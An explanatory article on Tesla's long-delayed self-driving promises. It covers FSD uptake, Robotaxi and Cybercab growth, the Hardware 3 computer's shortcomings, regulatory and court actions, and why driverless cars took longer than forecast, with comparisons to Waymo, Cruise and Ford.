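Supervised city driving reached most buyers almost three years late, but people do use it. More than 75% of Tesla's new customers in North America subscribed to it in the third quarter of 2026, according to 财联社. According to Tesla's account in *特斯拉2026年股东大会* (凤凰网科技, 2026), the software reached Finland and Italy in the last quarter of 2026, and drivers can use it in more than ten markets.

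Approvals abroad have also taken longer than Musk predicted. In January 2026 he expected Europe and China to approve the software in February, 刘 reports. Tesla listed China as a market in May, but in December Musk was still hoping for approval there and across the whole European Union by the end of that month.

A Tesla owner, rather than the company, eventually reported completing the coast-to-coast drive. Around New Year 2026, David Moss said his car had driven about 2,700 miles from Los Angeles to South Carolina with FSD on, including parking at chargers, without his taking over, though he had to supervise it the whole way. By the rule used earlier for crashes, a clean drive of that length shows only that the car needed help less than about once every 900 miles. Many owners also attempt long drives, and the ones who have to take over attract less attention. Even so, the drive shows how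 much the software had improved since 2017.

Tesla's Robotaxi service started small and has grown quickly. By October 2025 its Austin cars had covered more than a quarter of a million miles, all with an employee aboard, according to TeslaMagz's *Tesla Q3, 2025 earnings call*. Its Bay Area cars had covered over a million, with employees at the wheel driving or supervising.

In January 2026, Musk warned that Cybercab production would begin very slowly (Fortune, 2026). On 22 September, almost three weeks after the cars entered service, the Texas register listed 67 of them, according to 硅谷101. Ten weeks later it listed 1,107. Tesla plans to take the Cybercab to Las Vegas and Arizona next, which would be its first driverless service outside Texas and Florida.

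### Hardware 3

The clearest case of a promise Tesla has withdrawn concerns Hardware 3, the computer it installed in about 4 million cars from 2019 to early 2024.

The October 2016 assurance originally covered a computer built around an Nvidia chip. According to 硅谷101, Tesla soon found that this computer had no backup if its graphics processor failed, and added a second processor ten months later. In April 2019 Tesla replaced the Nvidia hardware with Hardware 3, which used a chip of its own design. Musk said that cars with Hardware 3 needed only better software for full self-driving. The first assurance was therefore wrong, but Tesla replaced the computers of earlier FSD buyers free of charge.

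Hardware 3 owners paid up to $15,000 for FSD and could reasonably expect the same treatment. Tesla's position then changed in stages:

- In October 2024 Musk said that Hardware 3 might not be good enough for unsupervised driving, and that Tesla would upgrade FSD buyers free if so. On the same earnings call, another executive said "All our vehicles today are Robotaxis", according to The Information.
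- In January 2025 he said that Tesla would have to replace the computers of people who had bought FSD.
- In October 2025 Tesla promised a reduced version of its software, "V14 Lite", for Hardware 3 in 2026, as Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) reported. It kept that promise. But Musk also told the same call that "with a software update" millions of cars would become self-driving, according to AlphaStreet, without excluding the older ones.
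- In April 2026 he said that Hardware 3 "simply does not have the capability" for unsupervised FSD. Notebookcheck's *Tesla to retrofit HW3 cars with AI4 computer and cameras* reported that an upgrade would have to replace the cameras too.
- In October 2026 Tesla left a question about Hardware 3 upgrades unanswered on its earnings call, although it was among the five most popular that shareholders had submitted, according to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*.

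The older cameras record about 1.2 megapixels and the newer ones about 5, so the older ones have roughly half as many pixels across the same view. By the formula given earlier, this roughly doubles the error in distances estimated by comparing two views.

On 3 December 2026 Musk gave shareholders a new explanation for the limits of the Hardware 3 computer. He said a fault in the chip's network controller, which came from an outside supplier's design, had cut the speed at which the computer can read its memory. Tesla had designed Hardware 3 to have about a third of the memory speed of its successor, AI4, but it has about an eighth. IT之家's *影响全球约400万辆特斯拉汽车，马斯克承认HW3硬件有缺陷* (2026) calculates from Tesla's published figures that Hardware 3 reads about 28 gigabytes a second, compared with 224 for AI4 and the 68 that Tesla announced for Hardware 3 in 2019.

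A computer has to read a network's parameters from memory each time it runs the network. If a network has a billion parameters of one byte each, running it 36 times a second requires reading 36 gigabytes a second. Hardware 3's announced memory speed would be enough for that, but its actual speed isn't. By the same calculation, version 15, with 10 billion parameters, would need 360 gigabytes a second, more than even AI4 can handle. Tesla must therefore store the parameters more compactly, use only some of them each time or run parts of the network less often. It could do the same for Hardware 3, but only with a much smaller network.

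Musk's account is consistent with what Tesla said before, since Electrek (2026) had already reported the one-eighth figure in April. It is harder to reconcile with the recollection of Kerry 刘向科, the former Tesla hardware manager, who told 硅谷101 that the first sample of the chip had essentially no faults and needed only small changes before production. Both could be right if nobody noticed the slow memory while Tesla's networks were small.

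Musk didn't name the supplier or say when Tesla found the fault. If Tesla knew about it while still selling the cars, the assurance was misleading rather than an honest underestimate of the computing needed. The fault doesn't explain the missed dates, though, because cars with AI4 don't drive unsupervised for their owners either.

Tesla now offers Hardware 3 owners who bought FSD a free transfer of the software to a new Tesla, with a discount on the car, but this doesn't help owners who want to keep their current car. Musk didn't say how large the discount would be or when it would start, and he announced no replacement computers, according to the German technology site WinFuture. He neither promised nor ruled out version 15 for the older cars.

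WinFuture cites an estimate that about 300,000 Hardware 3 owners bought FSD. Refunding all of them at the top price would cost $4.5 billion, but most paid less. More than 9,500 owners from 42 countries have joined a campaign organised in the Netherlands and are preparing legal claims for the price of the software and the lost value of their cars.

Tesla already uses AI4 in Model Ys that carry passengers without a driver, which it never did with Hardware 3. That is good evidence that AI4 is enough for the present service areas, though not for every road. Electrek warns that AI4 could prove inadequate as Hardware 3 did, since Tesla has announced a revised "AI4 Plus" for 2027, but the driverless service weakens that comparison.

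### Courts and regulators

California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla in 2022 of advertising its driver assistance as if the cars could drive themselves. After a hearing, an administrative judge found that the name "Autopilot" misled buyers and that "Full Self-Driving Capability" was false. The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days.

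The department adopted the finding in December 2025. It shelved the suspension of manufacturing and gave Tesla time to correct its marketing before any halt to sales. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name of FSD in 2024. In February 2026 the department said that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and dropped the suspension. Tesla sued to overturn the finding.

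France's consumer-protection agency ordered Tesla in June 2025 to stop making deceptive claims about FSD, and threatened a fine of €50,000 a day if it didn't comply within four months.

Buyers' lawsuits have got further than investors' in US courts, because buyers can point to a statement about the cars they were being sold. In 2024 a federal judge in San Francisco dismissed a suit by shareholders who said that Musk had misled them about self-driving. She found that many of the statements were forecasts, which US securities law largely protects when a company warns that they may not come true.

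In August 2025 another federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, let groups of Californians who had bought FSD sue Tesla in a class action. She held that they shared two questions: whether the cars lacked the sensors needed for a high level of autonomy, and whether Tesla's failure to demonstrate a long drive without human help showed that it couldn't deliver one. She did not decide whether Tesla had misled anyone.

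## Why did it take longer than promised, and are the missing sensors to blame?

Tesla missed its deadlines for driverless cars for ten years, and critics often blame the lack of lidar. If the critics are right, companies that used lidar should have come closer to meeting their deadlines, and Tesla's cars should fail mostly by misjudging where objects are. The record only partly supports this explanation, because other obstacles slowed every company in the field.

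### Rare events

The long tail gets its name from a graph that sorts driving situations from most common to rarest. The line drops steeply, then stays just above zero for a long way. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of rare situation, such as a sofa falling off a van, and each happens once in 10 million miles. A car that can't handle any of them fails about once every 10,000 miles. Solving ten kinds makes it fail only 1% less often. To reach one failure in a million miles, its engineers have to solve 990 kinds, including many that nobody on the team has thought of.

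Engineers also need many examples of each kind, some to train the network and others to test it. An event that happens once in a million miles takes about 100 million miles to happen 100 times. The table shows how long three fleets would take to encounter an event 100 times, assuming that test cars and taxis each cover 150 miles a day and that Tesla's customers together drive 130 million miles a day, as estimated earlier.

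| How often the event happens | Miles needed | 100 test cars | 4,000 taxis | Tesla's customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 10,000 miles | 1 million | 67 days | 2 days | 11 minutes |
| Once in 100,000 miles | 10 million | 1.8 years | 17 days | 2 hours |
| Once in 1 million miles | 100 million | 18 years | 5.5 months | 18 hours |
| Once in 10 million miles | 1 billion | 180 years | 4.6 years | 8 days |

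Once engineers have fixed the mistakes that happen every 10,000 miles, only rarer ones are left, so each tenfold gain in reliability takes about ten times as much driving. But a shortage of miles can't have been Tesla's main obstacle, because it had driven the most and still didn't finish first.

*"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) helps explain why miles are worth less than the table suggests. A training program adjusts a network's parameters by averaging the adjustments computed from many examples. Ordinary driving contains little information about safety, so the adjustments from it mostly cancel out. Only the rare dangerous moments consistently move the parameters in a useful direction.

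For example, suppose one clip in a million shows a dangerous moment and every clip moves a parameter by one unit. In 100 million clips, the 100 dangerous ones move it 100 units in the right direction. The ordinary clips move it in random directions, for a net change of typically about 10,000 units (the square root of 100 million). This noise is 100 times the useful signal, so training is almost as likely to make the car worse as better.

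Liu and Feng prove this more generally. If dangerous moments make up a share ρ of the data, learning from all the data gives an estimate whose variance is at least 1/ρ times as large as learning from the dangerous moments alone. If one clip in a million is dangerous, the program would need a million times as much data to estimate the right adjustment equally precisely. The proof assumes that ordinary clips change the network as much as dangerous ones do, which is most realistic early in training. Ordinary clips have little effect on a network that already handles ordinary driving well, so the extra data needed is probably smaller in practice.

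Training only on dangerous moments would avoid the problem, but it requires finding them first. Liu and Feng point out that crashes aren't enough, because the network also needs near misses in which the car did the right thing. Tesla uses triggers to find such clips, but they miss some.

### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's vision team until 2022, described the slow progress as a "march of nines" in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Software that works 90% of the time has one nine, software that works 99% of the time has two, and 99.9% makes three. He said each nine takes about the same amount of work, and guessed that Tesla had gained two or three in his five years there.

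At that pace, one nine takes roughly two years. The taxi fleet in the earlier invented example needed software about 450 times more reliable, or between two and three nines, which would take Tesla another four to seven years. Assuming that each nine takes the same amount of work also means assuming that the supply of useful data keeps growing about tenfold each time, through a larger fleet, better selection or simulation.

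The march of nines also explains why a good demonstration misleads people. A car that succeeds on 99 drives in 100 will probably impress any visitor, but a driverless taxi service needs a car thousands of times more reliable. Karpathy had a perfect ride in one of Waymo's cars around 2014 and thought the product was very close. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public six years later.

### Missing distance measurements

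The best argument for blaming the missing sensors concerns the years from about 2019 to 2022, when Tesla was rebuilding its perception software to locate kerbs and large vehicles accurately enough for driving. Lidar measures those positions directly. Karpathy told Patel that Waymo "had an early start because you can package up so many sensors". He prefers Tesla's approach, so the concession carries some weight.

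Crash records from that period support this. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes 211 crashes in which the front of a Tesla on Autopilot hit something in its path. For 109 of them, investigators could determine how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. In 59 of those, the driver would have had at least five seconds, during which a car at 65 miles per hour travels 145 metres. A good lidar would probably have detected a parked lorry or fire engine in time.

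But if a driver could have seen the hazard, the camera images probably showed it too, and Tesla's software failed to use them. Many of these cars also had radar. So the crashes are strong evidence that Tesla's perception was poor and that lidar would have helped, but weak evidence that cameras are inadequate. The more recent crashes in glare, fog and dust are better evidence against cameras because the images themselves were bad.

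The strongest evidence against blaming the missing sensors is Tesla's own driverless service, which it launched without adding lidar or bringing back radar. Missing distance measurements may have slowed the company, but they did not prevent the launch.

### Too little computing power

If a car needs a neural network anywhere near as large as the one in FSD version 15 to drive itself, no added sensor would have let the 2016 cars do so, because their computers were far too slow. Tesla has since admitted that its later Hardware 3 computer isn't good enough either.

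Waymo had more freedom in choosing a computer, since a taxi that earns fares all day can carry one that would cost too much or use too much power for a family car. Even so, Waymo says that models like the Gemini-trained one in its cars are too slow for real-time control. At 65 miles per hour, a car moves almost 10 metres between decisions if its network runs three times a second, but 0.8 metres if it runs 36 times.

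The early cars could never keep Tesla's promise because they lacked the computing power. That explains much less of the delay after 2023, when Tesla began fitting AI4, the computer its driverless Model Ys use. Tesla needed about three more years of software work before it ran a driverless service on that computer.

### Mistakes of judgement

Some of the most serious complaints about FSD have little to do with measuring distance. In October 2025, NHTSA (2025) began investigating the software for breaking traffic laws. The agency had 58 reports, covering 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered a junction against a red light, in at least some cases after coming to a complete stop. Other reports described FSD entering lanes of oncoming traffic or driving straight from a turn-only lane.

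Lidar can't detect the colour of a traffic light. A car that stops at a red light and then drives off while it is still red has probably detected the light and made a later mistake, perhaps by responding to the signal for the next lane. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests that its layout caused software errors. Tesla has since acted to correct the problem there.

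A detailed map might have prevented more of these mistakes than lidar, because it records which signal controls each lane and which way traffic runs. In a December 2025 letter, NHTSA (2025) asked Tesla whether the software had perceived the signals and markings accurately in each crash, and whether what it perceived conflicted with its map data. The answers would help separate perception errors from decision errors.

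A fatal crash in New Jersey is harder to classify. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, reports that a Model 3 drove through a stop sign in July 2025 and killed the 82-year-old driver of another car. Tesla told NHTSA that the car's driver assistance was on. The public record doesn't show whether this was FSD, which should stop at stop signs, or basic Autopilot, which doesn't respond to them.

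The petition about Robotaxis speeding in school zones is weaker evidence, since NHTSA (2026) lists only four incidents. The agency has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*). If the allegation is true, the software probably failed to work out that the lower limit was in force, which usually depends on a sign, a flashing light or the time of day.

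Waymo's cars, which have lidar, radar and detailed maps, have made the same type of mistake. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains why some of them drove past school buses displaying their stop signals. Waymo designs its cars not to block priority vehicles, including buses. In August 2025 it changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on because the software treated it as blocking the bus. The sensors were working throughout. Waymo received 12 citations and reported no collisions, and by 17 November it had corrected the software in all 3,067 affected cars.

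Human error then caused a similar mistake. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children and prompted a remote assistant to say whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant, in Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past, according to a preliminary report by the US crash investigation agency, the NTSB, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five human drivers also passed the bus.

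In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether Waymo's correction had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the correction (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Schools in Austin had recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*).

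Roadworks show the limits of lidar even more clearly, because cars with lidar can locate traffic cones precisely and still drive into closed lanes. On 18 May 2026 seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed freeway lane. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the roadworks, or both. Waymo updated the software in June, but its cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn.

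In May Waymo recalled 3,791 cars after one failed to stop completely at a flooded high-speed road, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. Cameras, lidar and radar can all help detect standing water, but none of them reliably measures its depth.

These recalls show that lidar isn't enough, but it may still be important. If lidar had prevented every crash caused by misjudged distance, Waymo's remaining failures would all have other causes, as most of them seem to. Tesla's record includes both kinds of failure, but the nine crashes in the low-visibility case and the 14 in the traffic-law case don't show which kind is more common, because investigators collected each set by looking for one type of failure.

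### Permits and proof

Musk often adds that his dates depend on regulators' approval. California's process was slow. Its Public Utilities Commission approved Waymo's service in four steps between July 2019 and August 2023, according to a Waymo filing. But Texas legalised driverless cars in 2017, and Tesla needed no special state permit when it launched its service in Austin in June 2025. It still kept an employee in every car for seven months, so the obstacle there was Tesla's lack of confidence in its software.

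Proving that a driverless car is safe takes longer than getting permission to run it. A company can't be sure that its cars are safe without a driver until they have driven millions of miles that way, and it shouldn't let them do that until it is fairly sure. Companies therefore start by removing the driver from a few cars on easy streets and expand in small steps, which takes years even if nothing goes wrong.

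Federal rules matter more for the Cybercab because it has no manual controls. On 3 September 2026, the day the Cybercab entered service, NHTSA (2026) opened an audit of how Tesla certified that the car meets federal safety standards, including whether Tesla treated some of them as not applying. The outcome could delay the Cybercab but wouldn't affect unsupervised driving in a Model Y with ordinary controls.

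### Reasons to name an early date

These obstacles don't explain why Tesla promised such early dates. Musk has said that self-driving technology will largely determine the company's long-term value, according to CBT News. A Reuters report on NHTSA's low-visibility case, which KSL published, describes robotaxis as the basis of Tesla's future while its car business struggles. Tesla also sold FSD for years on the promise of what it would do later, and buyers would pay more for a feature they expected next year than for one they expected in ten years.

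Musk's dates could also have come from honest optimism, and it is hard to tell from outside. Karpathy misjudged Waymo's progress in 2014, when he had nothing to sell. But honest optimists usually adjust their forecasts after a few misses. Jim Hackett, Ford's chief executive, admitted in 2019 that Ford had overestimated how soon self-driving cars would arrive. Musk kept predicting them about a year ahead for a decade, which suggests that being wrong had few consequences for him.

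### Companies with lidar were late too

Liu and Feng note that by 2015 several companies expected to mass-produce self-driving cars before 2020. All the companies in the table used lidar.

| Company | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Google (now Waymo) | 2012: self-driving cars for ordinary people within five years | First public driverless rides near Phoenix in October 2020 |
| Waymo | 2018: up to 20,000 Jaguars in the first two years of production, for as many as a million trips a day | About 4,000 cars in October 2026 |
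| Cruise (General Motors) | 2017: a large driverless ride service in cities in 2019 | Public rides in San Francisco from February 2022; lost its state permit in October 2023; General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024 |
| Ford, with Argo AI | 2016: a car with no steering wheel for ride services in 2021 | Never opened a driverless service; Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI in October 2022 |

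Waymo was giving more than 500,000 paid rides a week in August 2026, according to Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla’s self-driving*. That is about 70,000 a day, or 7% of the daily number Waymo had suggested in 2018.

Cruise used lidar, radar, cameras and detailed maps, but it lost its permit after a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of one of its cars. The Cruise car hit her, then dragged her about 6 metres while trying to pull over, because its software had misjudged the type of collision.

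Lidar didn't prevent delays, but the companies that used it and delivered were less late than Tesla. Google was about three years late and Cruise just over two, while Tesla was about eight years late, counting from its original target of 2017 to its first driverless rides. Ford and Argo AI also used lidar but gave up.

Tesla took less time than Waymo if the count starts when each company began work rather than when it made its promises. Google started its project in 2009 and took 11 years to open a driverless service. Tesla began writing its own perception software in 2016 and took a little over nine. Neural networks were much better by the time Tesla started, so this doesn't show that its method was faster. But it suggests that Waymo's lead of more than five years comes partly from its seven-year head start.

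Waymo also took a long time to get from a working car to a public service. It gave its first driverless ride on a public road in Austin in 2015, according to kvynlim's timeline in *Waymo*. Waymo reported in *Where the next 10 million miles will take us* (2018) that its cars had driven 10 million miles on public roads in 25 cities by October 2018, but it took two more years to open driverless rides to the public.

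### What else could explain Waymo's lead

Waymo differs from Tesla in several ways besides lidar, and each could have helped it remove the driver sooner:

- **Maps.** Waymo's detailed maps help in poor visibility and leave the computer free to deal with whatever has changed.
- **A limited area.** If half of the 1,000 rare situations in the earlier example never happen in the chosen part of a city, engineers have half as many to solve.
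- **Trained staff.** Waymo has specialist test drivers and remote assistants. Karpathy suspects that the remote staff do more than riders realise, although he says he doesn't know the details of Waymo's system.
- **Caution.** Waymo withdraws from roads its cars can't handle, as it did with freeways.

When Tesla launched Robotaxi, it adopted much of Waymo's way of operating, with small areas, limited hours, employees aboard at first and remote staff, but it didn't add lidar. Seven months later it was running some cars with nobody in them, which it had not achieved in nine years of trying to make customers' cars drive themselves anywhere. Trying to drive everywhere at once therefore probably delayed Tesla more than its sensors did. The comparison is rough, because Tesla's software and computers had also improved by 2025.

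Lidar probably mattered most at the beginning. Camera-only systems have closed most of the gap with lidar on the nuScenes recordings since 2019, so a company that wanted to remove the driver in 2020 had a much stronger reason to buy lidar than one starting today. Lidar could therefore explain much of Waymo's early lead even if it is no longer necessary.

### The "false summit"

In an August 2026 post, Waymo called the plan of improving a driver-assistance system until it can drive alone a "false summit", a climbing term for a peak that looks like the top from below but has higher ground behind it. Waymo argued that a system matures only when it is solely responsible for the driving, because that reveals situations which a human driver or a simulation might "unconsciously smooth over". The post didn't name Tesla, but Electrek read it as direct criticism of the company.

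The argument is right that companies learn less from supervised miles, for the reasons given earlier. But Waymo also learned from supervised driving, since it had employees at the wheel for most of its first 10 million miles. Waymo trained those employees to watch for mistakes and report them, while Tesla's customers are ordinary drivers.

Waymo's stronger claim is that only a purpose-built system can safely drive alone. Tesla's driverless taxi service is evidence against this, because its software grew out of Tesla's driver assistance, and customers' cars now run the same version. The service's safety record is still too short to compare with Waymo's, but it is already better than we would expect if driver assistance could not be developed into a safe driverless system.

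Tesla's supporters reply that its system will spread much faster once it works, because it needs no lidar or detailed maps. Karpathy also calls Tesla's strategy the more scalable one. The total mileage Tesla reports for Robotaxi rose about 26-fold between late July and early December, which gives this some support. Electrek wrote in August that Waymo covered 380,000 miles in a day, about two and a half times Tesla's daily average in late October and November.

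Rapid growth doesn't show whether Tesla's cars can keep driving safely as they encounter more streets. In August, Electrek saw no clear evidence that the software could handle unfamiliar places without help. Axios noted that Waymo's experience supports its argument, but that rapid advances in AI could still make a faster approach possible.

### Learned perception on unfamiliar roads

Waymo and Tesla both use neural networks that learned to perceive the road from examples. Their records show that such networks can support millions of miles of driving without a human at the wheel, in Tesla's case from camera images alone. Each company chose the streets and hours for this driving, and neither has shown that its networks are reliable on every road and in all weather. Choosing the area also limits which rare situations the cars meet, so a good record in one place is only partial evidence about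 another.

A fleet that has driven relatively few miles will have missed many rare situations. In a hypothetical case with 1,000 kinds of situation that each happen once in 10 million miles, a fleet that has driven 10 million miles would on average have missed about 370 of them. Waymo's 220 million miles would almost certainly include them all, but would miss about 80% of situations that happen once in a billion miles. More driving doesn't expose a fleet to situations that never occur in its service area, and Robotaxi's eight cities in Texas and Florida get almost no snow.
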